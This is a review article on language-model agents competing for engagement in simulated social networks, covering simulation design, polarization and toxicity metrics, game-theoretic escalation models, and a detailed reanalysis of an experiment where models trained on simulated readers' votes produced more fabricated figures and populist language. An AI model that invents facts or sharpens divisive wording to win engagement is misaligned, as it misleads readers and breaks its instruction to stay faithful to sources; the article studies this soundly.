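# Escalation among language model agents competing for engagement in simulated social networks

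## How agents, feeds and engagement rewards fit together

A simulated social network is a computer model of a platform such as X or Reddit in which programs take the place of users. In recent versions, a large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, drives each program, so the simulated users write their own posts, read one another's, vote, repost and follow. These programs are called language model agents, and they repeatedly read their surroundings and choose an action. Some researchers use them as cheap stand-ins for people, to test changes to a platform before paying for an experiment with real users. Others study the agents themselves, because companies, political campaigns and influencers have obvious reasons to let language models write for an audience. The audience responds with engagement, which can be likes, upvotes, reposts, comments, follows, or the choice of one post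 over a rival. The concern is that agents competing for engagement will move toward whatever attracts it, and become more toxic, deceptive, polarized or collusive as they do.

The method is recent. In 2022, Park and colleagues published work on language models that mimic human behavior, and in 2023 they built a virtual town, based on a video game, in which 25 agents planned and went about their days. *S³* (Gao, Lan et al., 2023) applied the idea to a social network, where agents could forward a post, write a new one or do nothing. By late 2024, *OASIS* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2024) could simulate X and Reddit with a million agents. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that not every action in OASIS involves a call to the language model, and not all agents are active all the time. In the million-agent run, an ordinary agent had a 0.01 probability of being activated at each of 60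 time steps, which averages 0.6 activations per agent, so more than half of the agents were probably never activated. A study of change over time needs agents that act repeatedly, and a few hundred of those can be more useful than a million that rarely act. Networks whose only members are agents, such as Chirper.ai and Moltbook, now also exist outside the laboratory.

### What an agent consists of

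An agent starts with a persona, a written description of the person it should act as. In *From Caricature to Collective Artifact*, Michailidis, Törnberg and Santos (2026) build personas from a large US election survey by turning each answer into a short sentence. One persona describes a married 32-year-old Californian with a graduate degree who voted for Joe Biden, is a strong Democrat, loves scientists, hates the National Rifle Association and likes wine tasting. A persona "loves" a group if the survey rating was 90 or more out of 100, and "hates" it if the rating was 10 or less. The agent's full persona is included in the prompt for every call to the model. Other agents see a public biography of at most 140 characters instead of the persona.

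A language model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so any memory is text that the software puts back into the prompt. *Simulating and Experimenting with Social Media Mobilization Using LLM Agents* (2025) warns that without this step agents lose track of their situation between sessions. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) gives each agent its last five time steps. *Learning to Make Friends* (Schneider, Tian and Rizoiu, 2025) keeps separate records of conversations, relationships and the agent's own opinions. The agents in *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (Tomašević, Cvetković and colleagues, 2025) have no internal memory and receive the recent thread from the server instead, so they can hardly learn which of their own posts did well.

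Then comes the feed, the set of posts that the agent reads. Li and colleagues show 40 posts at a time. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, show ten, five from accounts the agent follows and five popular ones from strangers. A ranking rule decides what gets in and in what order. For its Reddit version OASIS uses a formula that Reddit once disclosed:

h = log₁₀(max(|u − d|, 1)) + sign(u − d) × (t − t₀) / 45,000

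Here u and d are a post's upvotes and downvotes, t is its submission time in seconds, and t₀ is a fixed starting date. Since 45,000 seconds is 12.5 hours, a post with 100 net upvotes ranks level with one that has 10 and is 12.5 hours newer. Once downvotes outnumber upvotes, the time term turns negative and the post drops below every post with a positive balance, so one early vote can matter a great deal. When Yang and colleagues gave comments a single artificial dislike, those comments ended with clearly lower scores among agents than among people in a comparable experiment. The researchers attributed this to herd behavior, though the ranking rule may have contributed.

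Last, the agent needs a list of permitted actions. OASIS offers 21, including muting an account and doing nothing, while Schneider and colleagues offer four: post, comment, send a direct message or pass. Most simulations also limit how many actions an agent may take per step. *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026) found that a curated feed can increase engagement, but that this effect is hidden when agents already use their whole allowance.

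### One round, step by step

Usman and Williamson (2026), in *Peer-Voted LLM-Agent Stress Tests Find Feed-Induced Lexical Convergence*, run about the simplest complete version of the loop. In each trial, twelve agents spend six rounds discussing a policy question, such as whether platforms should label AI content. Their starting opinions are spread evenly from strong support to strong opposition. In the first round, each agent has only its persona and the topic to work from. It writes a post of up to 180 characters and records its current opinion. Each agent then likes, downvotes or skips up to five posts by others. The software sorts the posts by likes, and in the next round each agent reads five of them, then writes and votes again.

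Each round's output becomes the next round's input, so even a slight preference among the voters can compound. The details of this loop vary. Larooij and Törnberg activate one randomly chosen agent per step, so each of their 500 agents gets about 20 turns over 10,000 steps. In *Multilingual Agent-Based World Modeling for Social Science* (2025), agents also extract weighted takeaways from what they read and store them in long-term memory. In some experiments, the voters are a simulated audience of language models that play readers and don't post or compete themselves.

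### Three routes from engagement to behavior

Training on engagement can change what agents write. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) have a model write two posts about the same news article, and twenty simulated readers, each with a persona, state which they prefer. They then fine-tune the model on the post that most readers chose and the reasoning that preceded it, and discard the other post. In a second variant, the model also learns to predict the readers' comments. Nobody tells the model to exaggerate, but if exaggeration wins votes, training makes it more likely. Because training changes the model's weights, the effect persists when those readers are no longer present.

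Feedback can also act through the prompt alone, with the weights untouched. This is adaptation in context. In one of the reward schemes of Schneider and colleagues, the software converts the likes and dislikes on an agent's posts into a score:

F = ½ × (1 + tanh(net likes / (number of posts × number of other agents)))

If an agent has ten peers and its one post gets eight likes and two dislikes, it has 6 net likes, or 0.6 per peer, which gives a score F of about 0.77. Ten likes and no dislikes would give 0.88, and no votes would give 0.5. The reward combines this score with the share of the agent's actions that were posts, so an agent can raise its reward by pleasing its peers or by posting more often. The reward is included in the next round's prompt, where the agent plans how to earn more. This adaptation disappears if the agent's memory is erased, whereas changes made by training would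 remain.

Ranking is the remaining route, and it doesn't require any individual agent to have a goal. Tomašević and colleagues do not ask their agents to seek attention, but their feed ranks posts by likes plus dislikes, so a widely disliked post can rise as high as a widely liked one. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) ranks posts by comments and recency, and needed a cap on posting to stop agents running on one model from flooding the platform. A post's position can also strongly affect how much engagement it gets. When Li and colleagues inserted two news posts at random places in each 40-post feed, news drew 7.6% of agents' engagement. With two news posts in first and third place, the share was 40.8%.

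That experiment measured reactions, whereas Usman and Williamson measured wording. Agents that read a ranked feed ended up with slightly more similar wording than agents that saw only the topic, by about 0.008 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1. But the control group saw no peer posts at all, so the difference could come from reading peer posts, from the ranking, or from both. Isolating the effect of ranking would require a third group that reads the same posts unranked, which Usman and Williamson name as the next step.

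### Escalation and what resembles it

Escalation is a rise in harmful content over time caused by agents responding to rewards or to one another. A chart showing a rise is not enough to establish escalation, because several other things can produce a similar chart.

Escalation is most often confused with a high starting level. Michailidis and colleagues asked their agents, before any interaction, to rate their own party and the opposing one from 0 to 100. The gap between the two ratings was 15 points wider than among the survey respondents behind the personas. A network of such agents will look polarized whatever the feed does. Toxicity can also come from the setup. In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025), agents given only a description wrote few toxic replies, and toxicity appeared when the prompt included a real user's comments. El and Zou's figures show why researchers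 must distinguish level from change. Before training, their Llama model put disinformation in 7.78% of its social media posts and their Qwen model in 1.66%. After training with reader comments, Llama had fallen to 5.53% and Qwen had risen to 4.79%, so Qwen got worse but still produced disinformation less often than Llama. Detecting such a change requires measurements from before the reward begins and, if the change is gradual, from many rounds afterward.

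Random drift is harder to exclude. Language models choose words partly by chance, and the effects accumulate when outputs are fed back in as inputs. Repetition alone can also alter an answer, so *The Judge is Part of the Experiment* (2026) includes a control in which an agent answers the same question a second time without seeing anyone else's view. The equivalent control for engagement is a parallel run with the same agents, topics and number of rounds, but with the reward removed by withholding votes or replacing them with random ones. For training, it would be a model fine-tuned on posts picked at random from each pair. Many designs lack such a comparison. In *Do LLM-Driven Agents Exhibit Engagement Mechanisms?* (2026), for instance, the experimenters varied how many posts agents saw and how active other users appeared, but popularity counts built up during each run, so their effect is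 difficult to separate from that of time.

Each condition also needs more than one run. Larooij and Törnberg ran an identical simulation five times, and their index of partisan separation, explained below, ranged from −0.74 to −0.89. Tomašević and colleagues, who ran theirs 30 times, note that nearly all earlier studies report a single run. Having thousands of posts in a run does not solve this, because the posts influence each other. Usman and Williamson therefore group their 448 runs into 112 sets of four and treat each set, rather than each post, as a single observation. Each set contains one run for each condition, all with the same model, topic and random seed (the number that fixes the chance element).

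A few agents can also raise the average. Tomašević and colleagues draw each agent's allowance of actions from a steep distribution between 1 and 10; by its formula, about three agents in four get one action and roughly one in 400 gets ten. They separately give 5% of agents a moderate propensity to toxicity. If one of those agents receives a large allowance or joins late, the forum's overall toxicity rises even though no agent's behavior has changed. To detect this, researchers can follow each agent across rounds and check how the harm is distributed among agents. Hashemi and Macy (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, checked the distribution on Chirper.ai by grouping agents by their number of toxic posts and computing each group's share of the total. Most of the toxic content came from the many moderately toxic agents rather than a few extreme ones.

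### Measuring toxicity, polarization and attention

Toxicity scores usually come from an automatic classifier. For most of the past decade that meant Perspective API, a free service from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw that gives each text a score between 0 and 1. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) explains that the score reflects the classifier's confidence that a text is toxic, assuming that half of all texts are. A score of 0.8 therefore does not mean that a post is twice as severe as one at 0.4, or that 80% of readers would object. Researchers then choose a cut-off, such as the 0.5 used by Hashemi and Macy, often without much justification. The classifier also judges each text without its conversation, so it can miss hostility that depends on context.

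The classifier's worst defect for studying change is that Jigsaw retrained it without announcing each new version. When other researchers rescored a standard set of prompts with a later version, the number labeled toxic fell by 49%. Posts from different months are comparable only if the same version scored them all. Soon nobody will be able to check this, because Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* gives December 31, 2026 as the last day of service. Hartmann and colleagues also dispute the official definition, which ties toxicity to remarks likely to drive people out of a discussion. They cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's feeds reduced the time they spent there. If that holds generally, an engagement reward may favor content that the definition treats as likely to drive people away.

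Deception has to be measured differently, because a polite post can be false. El and Zou give a stronger model, GPT-4o, both the news article and the post and ask it whether the post is problematic. Human evaluators then checked whether its judgments were accurate. Such checks are necessary because language model judges can disagree. In an exploratory test by Usman and Williamson, two of them labeled agents' stances toward misinformation and agreed in only 43.6% of cases.

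Polarization can mean a widening gap in feelings, as in the 0-to-100 ratings above, or a separation of the network into camps. For the latter the usual measure is the E-I index, where E counts ties between groups (external) and I counts ties within them (internal):

E-I = (E − I) / (E + I)

If 8 of 100 follower ties cross party lines, the index is (8 − 92) / (8 + 92) = −0.84, the average that Larooij and Törnberg report for their basic platform. A value of −1 means that every tie stays within a party, and +1 means that every tie crosses party lines. Random following gives an index of zero only if the two parties are equal in size. If one party has 80% of the agents, random following produces 32 cross-party ties in 100 and an index of −0.36, even without any partisan preference.

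Attention inequality is a matter of how unevenly followers or reposts fall, and the Gini coefficient expresses it in one number. It adds up the differences between all pairs of accounts and scales the sum by the average:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n² × mean)

If four accounts have 0, 0, 2 and 8 followers, the differences between the six pairs are 0, 2, 8, 2, 8 and 6. These add up to 26, and the double sum is 52 because it counts each pair twice. The mean is 2.5, so G = 52 / (2 × 4² × 2.5) = 0.65. G would be 0 if the accounts had equal shares and 0.75 if one account had all ten followers. The maximum for n accounts is 1 − 1/n, which approaches 1 only in a large population.

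Larooij and Törnberg found Gini coefficients of 0.83 for followers and 0.94 for reposts, with a tenth of the posts receiving 90% of all reposts. Inequality this high increases the reward for writing one of the most popular posts, though it is not itself toxic or deceptive. It also depends heavily on how the feed ranks posts. When posts from strangers appeared in order of time instead of popularity, the coefficient for followers fell to 0.51.

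## What game theory predicts when posters compete for attention

Game theory studies choices whose payoffs depend on what others choose. Its central concept is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which nobody can gain by changing only their own. An equilibrium can still be bad for everyone, which is the main theoretical reason to expect escalation.

### Two posters and 100 units of attention

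Suppose two posters share 100 units of attention. Two plain posts get 50 each. A sensational post takes 60 from a plain rival's audience and its own combined, leaving the rival 40, and two sensational posts split the attention evenly again. Being sensational costs a poster 5, perhaps in effort or lost trust. A poster's payoffs are then:

| | Rival is plain | Rival is sensational |
|---|---|---|
| Stay plain | 50 | 40 |
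| Be sensational | 60 − 5 = 55 | 50 − 5 = 45 |

A sensational post is the better choice whatever the rival does, so both posters choose it and end at 45. If both had stayed plain, each would have had 50. This is a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player's sensible choice leaves both worse off. The rise in disinformation that El and Zou measured in their retrained Qwen model resembles this outcome.

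A sensational post earns 5 units more than a plain one, whichever kind the rival posts, so any penalty above 5 removes the incentive to sensationalize. With a penalty of 6, a sensational post earns 49 against a plain rival and 39 against a sensational one, while a plain post earns 50 and 40. If moderators miss some sensational posts, the penalty has to be larger.

Repetition can have the same effect as a penalty. Suppose each poster stays plain as long as the other does, and turns sensational for good after a single breach. Breaking the truce earns 55 once and 45 in every later round, instead of 50 throughout. If δ is the weight of the next round relative to this one, staying plain pays when

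50 / (1 − δ) ≥ 55 + 45δ / (1 − δ)

which simplifies to δ ≥ 0.5. The next round must count at least half as much as this one.

Posters can reach such an agreement without communicating. Economists usually worry about tacit agreement because sellers can use it to keep prices high, but here it spares readers sensational posts. A platform that suppressed all coordination among agents might therefore remove a useful restraint. The agreement is fragile because it requires that each poster can see what the other does and that neither knows which round is the last. If they knew, breaking the agreement in that round would bring no later penalty, so both would break it then, and the same reasoning would apply to each earlier round. Even when both conditions hold, constant sensationalism by both posters is also an equilibrium.

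The truce also depends on the cost of 5 for a sensational post. A language model can write a sensational post with about as little effort as a plain one. If the extra cost is zero, two sensational posters earn 50 each, the same as under the truce. Breaking the truce then earns a poster 60 once and loses nothing later, so the truce fails however patient the posters are, and only a penalty above 10 would deter them. The posters end up no worse off than under the truce, and any harm falls on the readers.

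### Why escalation can stop, and what restarts it

Sensationalism comes in degrees. Let s₁ and s₂ be the intensity of the two posters' content, and let the first poster's payoff be

50 + s₁ − s₂ − 0.125 × s₁²

Each extra unit of intensity wins a poster one unit of attention, but at a growing penalty. Going from 3 to 4 adds a penalty of 0.875, so it is worth doing, but going from 4 to 5 adds 1.125, more than the attention gained. The derivative of the poster's payoff, 1 − 0.25s₁, equals zero at s₁ = 4, whatever the rival does. Escalation therefore stops with both posters at 4, where they split the attention evenly and each earn 48 after a penalty of 2. Both would be better off if they both stayed at zero.

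Escalation can start again if the feed amplifies small leads. If each unit of intensity wins two units of attention, both posters move to an intensity of 8 and earn only 42.

Escalation can also restart when readers grow used to strong content, if this lowers the penalty for posting it. If all posts simply feel a little weaker than before, nothing changes, because attention depends on the difference in intensity between the two posters. Suppose instead that readers punish only intensity above the level they are used to, h, so that the penalty for posting at intensity s is 0.125 × (s − h)², and h is the previous round's intensity. A poster who looks one round ahead then chooses h + 4, and intensity climbs from 4 to 8 to 12 without limit. If h is only half the previous round's intensity, intensity rises from 4 to 6 to 7 and levels off at 8.

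### Clickbait and quality under engagement ranking

In the example the cost of sensationalism is simply given. In *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024), Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier derive part of the restraint from readers' freedom to leave. Two or more creators each make one piece of content and choose how much quality to put in and how many gaming tricks, such as clickbait headlines or offensive wording. Both raise engagement, and gaming does so more cheaply. Readers value quality, dislike gaming, and refuse a piece that is worth less to them than doing something else. The platform shows each reader the most engaging piece among those the reader would accept. Its creator receives 1, while every creator pays the cost of production. In the simplest version, with quality q and gaming g,

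engagement = q + g

value to the reader = q − g/t + α

cost to the creator = q + γg

Here t is the reader's tolerance for gaming, α is the value of a post made without effort, and γ, assumed to be below 1, is the cost of gaming relative to quality.

If all creators made the same fixed choice, one could win by putting in slightly more effort, so at equilibrium they randomize how much effort they put in. To compete for a given kind of reader, a creator adds gaming, such as a lurid headline, and only enough quality to keep that reader from leaving. When readers are identical and gaming takes effort, posts with more gaming therefore also have higher quality.

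Immorlica and colleagues looked for this pattern in a survey of 1,730 Twitter users, who assessed tweets from their own feeds. Angrier tweets had more favorites, but the correlation was weak, at 0.131 in the engagement-ranked feed and 0.086 in the chronological one. The test also uses favorites to measure quality, so it may show only that anger attracts likes. *Ranking by engagement* (2023) takes nearly the opposite view, that the content with the highest predicted engagement is very often poor, with scams and misleading headlines among its examples. Part of the disagreement arises because the model assumes readers can judge a post before consuming it, while scams work on people who can't.

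Making gaming take more effort can lower the quality that readers consume. This follows from the formulas in a simple case with two creators, t = 1 and α = 0. No creator's total effort exceeds 1, the value of winning, and each unit of quality comes with one unit of gaming. When gaming takes no effort, all effort goes to quality, and the average quality consumed is 0.67. When gaming takes half as much effort as quality, a third of the effort goes to gaming and the average drops to 0.44. Immorlica and colleagues suggest that platforms might do better to publish their ranking formulas, so that creators waste less effort finding out how to game them.

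This result is compatible with the two-poster example, where a penalty works, because gaming also falls here, from 0.67 to 0.44, and γ stays below 1 throughout. If a penalty pushed γ above 1, quality would become the easier way to win, gaming would disappear and average quality would return to 0.67. A weak penalty may therefore be worse for quality than no penalty, even where a strong one succeeds.

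Readers can also be worse off than under random ranking. If an effortless post has some value to them (α above zero), random ranking preserves that value, because creators gain nothing by gaming. Under engagement ranking, if gaming takes no effort, creators add tricks until the value is gone. This holds when all readers are alike; with two kinds of reader, either ranking can be better for them. Engagement ranking can also produce less engagement than ranking by quality. When readers differ widely in their tolerance for tricks, each creator aims at one kind of reader, can win only a small part of the audience, and so invests less.

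Habituation can also restart escalation through the tolerance parameter, t. In the case above with γ = 0.5, doubling t from 1 to 2 raises average gaming in the posts consumed from 0.44 to 0.67 and lowers quality from 0.44 to 0.33.

### Selective readers and rivals who retaliate

Readers may also stop being selective. Chujyo, Okada and colleagues (2026), in *An attention economy model of co-evolution between content quality and audience selectivity*, let providers choose high or low effort while readers either search for good content, at a cost, or take whatever comes. Nobody calculates an optimum; strategies that pay better simply spread. Poor content with passive readers is always a stable state, and it is the only one when

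mσ(1 − σ)(b_H − b_L) < c_A

where m is the number of items, σ the fraction a reader can attend to, b_H − b_L the extra benefit of a good item and c_A the cost of being selective. With 20 items, σ = 0.5 and an extra benefit of 1, the left side is 5, so a selection cost of 10 leads to collapse. Providers' pay does not appear in the condition. Paying more per view cannot prevent collapse if readers find it too costly to tell good from bad. A language model that receives two posts side by side in its prompt has almost no search to do, which may make some simulated audiences more selective than people.

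Rivals can also respond to one another, which they have no reason to do in the two-poster example. In *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (2024), Amini, Bayiz and colleagues have two players, each controlling five news sources, compete for the opinions of 500 simulated people. Misinformation brings immediate influence but lowers a source's credibility, which is a running average of its past accuracy. Skeptical people discount sources with low credibility. When one player spreads more misinformation than at equilibrium, the other's best response is to spread more too.

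When credibility matters enough, the players move misinformation from their radical sources to their centrist ones, which reduces polarization but increases exposure to misinformation. Part of the polarization is built into the model, because the players' reward gives far more weight to committed supporters than to moderates.

### Creators who use generative AI

*Human vs. Generative AI in Content Creation Competition* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2024) models creators whose share of attention is proportional to their output, adjusted for quality. A creator can work by hand or use AI for free, but the AI's output depends on how much human work exists for it to learn from. With one topic and some conditions on growth rates, the model has an equilibrium in which the least efficient creators switch to AI. If the number of creators grows much faster than the audience, almost all of them switch.

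When there are several topics, a stable outcome may not exist. Yao and colleagues construct a case in which creator A adopts AI and B responds by working less. The AI then has less to learn from, so A goes back to manual work, B adopts AI in turn, and the cycle repeats. If a short simulation captured only one phase of such a cycle, researchers could mistake it for escalation.

Instability also appears when creators' AI tools reuse one another's work. Ohayon, Taitler and Ben-Porat (2026) show in *Content Creation with Spillovers* that creators may then cut their own effort and rely on that of others. Neither giving all attention to the best post nor dividing it in proportion to quality guarantees a stable outcome. They propose capping each creator's share in advance, then giving the creator a portion of it based on their own quality and withholding the rest. In the two-poster example, a sensational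 post could then no longer take 10 units from its rival. But if the platform measured quality by engagement, the post might still get more of its own share.

Free AI generation can also make content more uniform. In *Content Platform GenAI Regulation via Compensation* (2026), Chaimanowong models an AI post as a random draw from whatever the AI tends to produce. Some subjects get too many posts and niche ones too few, which reduces the platform's own revenue. The platform can bring back human-made content by sharing part of that revenue with some creators, and it doesn't need an AI detector to do so.

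In these models, AI is a tool or a background competitor. In *LLM Active Alignment*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) instead let language models run the accounts and choose which groups of readers to speak for. An account gains from addressing large groups and loses from contradicting itself or resembling its rivals. At equilibrium, every account may ignore the same group, a harm that a toxicity classifier would not detect. With two accounts and two groups holding 80% and 20% of readers, the formulas imply that both accounts speak only for the majority if the weight on resembling a rival is below 0.6 times the weight on audience size.

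### What the models leave out

Most of these models assume that posters maximize their payoff, but language model agents often do not. Amini and colleagues instead model players who stay near a habitual policy and choose better options more often, but not always the best one. Applied to the two posters, the rule multiplies the habitual odds of a sensational post by e^(5λ), where λ measures sensitivity to payoff and the incentive has no effect at λ = 0. At λ = 0.2, a poster that is habitually sensational 5% of the time rises to 12.5%, and one that starts at 50% rises to 73%. A language model trained to be polite could therefore escalate and still look mild.

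The value of λ for a given agent has to be measured experimentally. *CHASE* (2026) offers some evidence that adaptation without any equilibrium calculation can be enough. Simulated creators in six domains repeatedly rewrote their content for a fixed language model ranker, and what the ranker rewarded became less closely aligned with independent judgments of quality. Control runs distinguished this decline from the effect of arbitrary rewriting, though the dynamics differed considerably between domains.

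Differences in what readers prefer can also change the two-poster result. The 60/40 split could mean that 60 readers in 100 prefer sensational posts and 40 prefer plain ones. If a third poster joins two sensational ones, it gets all 40 readers who prefer plain posts by staying plain, but only 33.3 − 5 = 28.3 by turning sensational. The two sensational posters get 30 − 5 = 25 each and would get 20 by turning plain, so no poster gains by switching. Here an extra competitor gives some readers the plain posts they wanted, whereas in the model of Immorlica and colleagues, differences among readers can reduce investment in quality.

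These models treat harmful content only as a way to win attention, so they don't predict that an agent may insult someone because its persona suggests it, or repeat a falsehood that nobody clicks on. The greater appeal of harmful content is also an assumption. If a sensational post competing with a plain one drew 40 units of attention instead of 60, staying plain would be the best choice whatever the rival did, and competition would make posts milder.

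## Models trained to win over a simulated audience

To test whether harmful posts attract more attention than harmless ones, El and Zou ran an experiment in October 2025, which they later extended. They trained language models to win votes from an audience of other language models, then counted how many of the trained models' texts were harmful. The models became better at competing but produced more harmful text, a result El and Zou named Moloch's Bargain. Their most striking figure is a 188.6% rise in disinformation on social media. The rise is real, but smaller and less general than the figure suggests.

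### The contest

The trained models were Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which have open weights and are small enough to train on a single graphics processor. They wrote social media posts about CNN and Daily Mail articles, sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, and short speeches for congressional candidates. Each task had 1,024 source texts for training and another 1,024 for testing. The social media prompt asked for a post that would get the most likes "while staying faithful to the facts", so a model that invented something was breaking its instructions.

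OpenAI's gpt-4o-mini played the 20 readers. Their personas came from a dataset that includes film characters, such as Dorothy from *The Wizard of Oz* and an embittered Shakespearean actor from *Galaxy Quest*. Each reader saw two posts, wrote down some thoughts and chose one of the posts to like. Fabrication carried very little risk because the readers never saw the news article and could catch an invented death toll only if gpt-4o-mini happened to know the real one.

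During training, the two posts were drafts by the same model. In the test, the trained model competed against its untrained version, and a 50% win rate meant a tie.

### Training on votes and on comments

El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning takes the post that most readers chose, along with its reasoning, and adjusts the model's weights to make that text more probable. Training minimizes the quantity

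L_RFT(θ) = −E[log π_θ(m_y | a)]

where a is the article, m_y is the winning post with its reasoning, π_θ is the probability that a model with weights θ gives to that text, and E is an average over the articles.

The formula omits the margin of victory, so a post that wins by 11 votes to 9 counts as much as one that wins by 20 to 0. It also omits the losing post, so the model learns to do more of what won without learning directly what to avoid. Fabrication can spread under this rule if a draft with an invented figure wins and becomes training material. It can also spread if readers like vivid, specific posts, because the model may then add details that the article lacks.

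The other method, text feedback, also trains the model to predict the thoughts that readers wrote before voting:

L_TFB(θ) = L_RFT(θ) − λ × E[Σᵢ log π_θ(tᵢ | a, m₁, m₂)]

Here tᵢ is reader i's comment, the sum runs over all 20 readers, and m₁ and m₂ are the two posts. The weight λ was 1. Comments can identify the phrase that made a post win, which votes alone can't show. But El and Zou acknowledge that the model may simply be learning gpt-4o-mini's stylistic taste.

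Both methods made a single pass through the 1,024 training examples in batches of 16, for a total of 64 weight updates. A run took one to two hours on one processor, so almost anyone who wants to run accounts for profit could do this kind of training.

### More wins and, mostly, more harm

After training, both models' posts won more than half of their contests against the untrained model's posts. With text feedback, Qwen won 57.5% and Llama won 52.4%. With rejection fine-tuning, Qwen won 55.4% and Llama won 52.8%. GPT-4o then checked the test texts with one yes-or-no question for each kind of harm. The table gives the percentage of texts that it flagged.

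| Task and harm | Model | Untrained | Rejection fine-tuning | Text feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 1.66 | 3.97 | 4.79 |
| | Llama | 7.78 | 6.64 | 5.53 |
| Social media: unsafe encouragement | Qwen | 1.60 | 1.69 | 1.86 |
| | Llama | 0.98 | 1.24 | 1.37 |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 0.91 | 1.43 | 1.27 |
| | Llama | 2.28 | 2.41 | 2.60 |
| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 5.70 | 6.97 | 7.23 |
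| | Llama | 5.08 | 6.41 | 6.41 |
| Elections: populism | Qwen | 26.69 | 30.01 | 29.87 |
| | Llama | 23.02 | 24.45 | 24.97 |

Of the 20 comparisons between a trained model and its untrained version, 18 show a rise. Both exceptions are Llama's disinformation on social media.

El and Zou's abstract pairs each gain in success with a rise in harm, but two of the three pairs combine results from different models or training methods. Only the social media figures all come from one trained model. The 6.3% gain in sales comes from Llama after rejection fine-tuning, which raised its misrepresentation by 5.7%, while the 14.0% rise in misrepresentation that the abstract reports comes from Llama after text feedback. The 4.9% gain in votes is Llama's, but the rises in disinformation and populism are Qwen's.

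These percentages are based on small numbers of flagged posts. Qwen's 188.6% rise in disinformation is an increase from 17 posts to 49 out of 1,024, which is too large to put down to chance. Its 16.3% rise in unsafe encouragement is an increase from 16 posts to 19, which could easily be chance. In a rough calculation that treats the posts as independent, Qwen's disinformation on social media is the only rise in the table that exceeds two standard errors. The reported averages cover three runs, but these repeated GPT-4o's judgments, not the training.

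The fact that 18 of the 20 changes are increases is still some evidence of a real effect. It is weaker evidence than it would be if the comparisons were independent, because both trained versions of a model are compared with the same baseline. If that baseline was low by chance, both comparisons would show a rise.

The two versions of the work also report different averages from the same data. The average rise in social media disinformation is 47.4% in the first version and 71.1% in the revision. The four changes are +139.2%, +188.6%, −14.7% and −28.9%, which add up to 284.2. The revision divides this sum by four, but the first version divided it by six because it counted the two untrained models as changes of zero. The correction raised the other averages by half as well, including the average for misrepresentation, which rose from 19.4% to 29.1%.

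Even the corrected average is a poor summary, because Qwen's very low starting point gives it a huge percentage increase that outweighs Llama's decline. The average disinformation rate itself rose from 4.72% of posts to 5.23%, an increase of 11%.

### What GPT-4o was counting

This experiment defines "disinformation" narrowly, as numbers or other quantitative claims that GPT-4o judged to be absent from the source. In one example, an article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing in Quetta, Pakistan. The untrained model mentioned no number, the model after rejection fine-tuning correctly gave 78, and the model after text feedback wrote 80. That error may matter in crisis reporting, but few people would call it disinformation. The definition also excludes falsehoods that contain no quantitative claim, while it includes correct figures that are missing from the source.

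The question for sales was whether a pitch recommends, justifies or plays down unfair commercial practices, which isn't quite the same as whether it deceives. GPT-4o seems to have interpreted this as intended. El and Zou give the example of a pitch for a watch case that mentions soft silicone, a material absent from the product description. The test for populism was charged language such as "take back", and one trained model wrote of the "radical progressive left's assault on our Constitution". Such a line may be divisive without containing any checkable falsehood.

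To validate the detectors, the researchers labeled 100 examples by hand, 20 for each question. GPT-4o agreed with them on 88. It got 18 out of 20 right on every question except unsafe encouragement, where it missed four of the ten harmful posts. This is reassuring about obvious cases, but 20 examples are too few to show much about detecting harms that occur in 2% to 5% of posts. For social media disinformation, GPT-4o wrongly flagged one of ten clean posts. From that sample alone, the true rate of false alarms could be below 1% or above 40%. But GPT-4o flagged only 1.66% of the untrained Qwen's posts, so the rate can't be much higher than that. The most important question is whether GPT-4o makes the same mistakes on posts from the trained and untrained models. If trained models merely use more numbers, false alarms could rise along with real fabrications. Hand-labeling equal samples from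 the trained and untrained models would settle this.

### Did the harm win the votes?

The idea of a bargain implies that the model gains votes by behaving worse. Invented numbers explain at most a quarter of the 7.5 points that Qwen's win rate gained after text feedback, unless GPT-4o missed a great many fabrications. The share of Qwen's posts with unsupported numbers was 3.13 percentage points higher after the feedback. Even if each of these extra posts won its contest, when an ordinary post would have won half the time, they would add only about 1.6 points to the win rate. The rest of the gain most likely came from the style of writing.

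If that is right, the harm is largely a by-product, and a company could delete posts with unsupported figures and keep most of its advantage. The result would then be less ominous than the name suggests, but a company that never checks its posts could still do harm by publishing fabrications it hadn't sought. The readers in this experiment gave companies no reason to check.

El and Zou's evidence for the link is a strong positive correlation between success and harm in eight of the ten combinations of model and type of harm. But each combination has only three data points: the untrained model, which is at zero on both scales, and the two trained versions. When both trained versions win more and misbehave more, a positive correlation is likely whatever the cause.

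El and Zou compare their trained models only with untrained ones, so their experiment can't separate the effect of training models to win from the effect of fine-tuning itself. Fine-tuning can weaken a model's earlier training in honesty or caution even when the new examples are innocuous. A comparison with a model fine-tuned on randomly chosen drafts would be a better test.

### A different audience

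In the revision, El and Zou repeated the experiment with readers who had no biography, only a randomly assigned age, sex, income level, education level and urban or rural home. Training again raised the win rate in every task. Harm rose less consistently, in 13 of the 20 comparisons.

Populism and misrepresentation rose for both models under both methods, so those effects don't seem to depend on the voters being film characters. On social media, however, harm rose in only two of eight comparisons. Disinformation and unsafe encouragement each fell in three of four cases, while the trained models won between 52.4% and 55.8% of their contests. Across both audiences, harm on social media rose in eight comparisons and fell in eight. The average disinformation rate across the two models and two methods barely changed with the second audience, from 4.28% to 4.31%.

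El and Zou suggest that populist language appeals to almost everyone, while the appeal of disinformation depends on a reader's worldview, which comes through in a biography but not in a list of demographic facts. This idea is plausible but untested.

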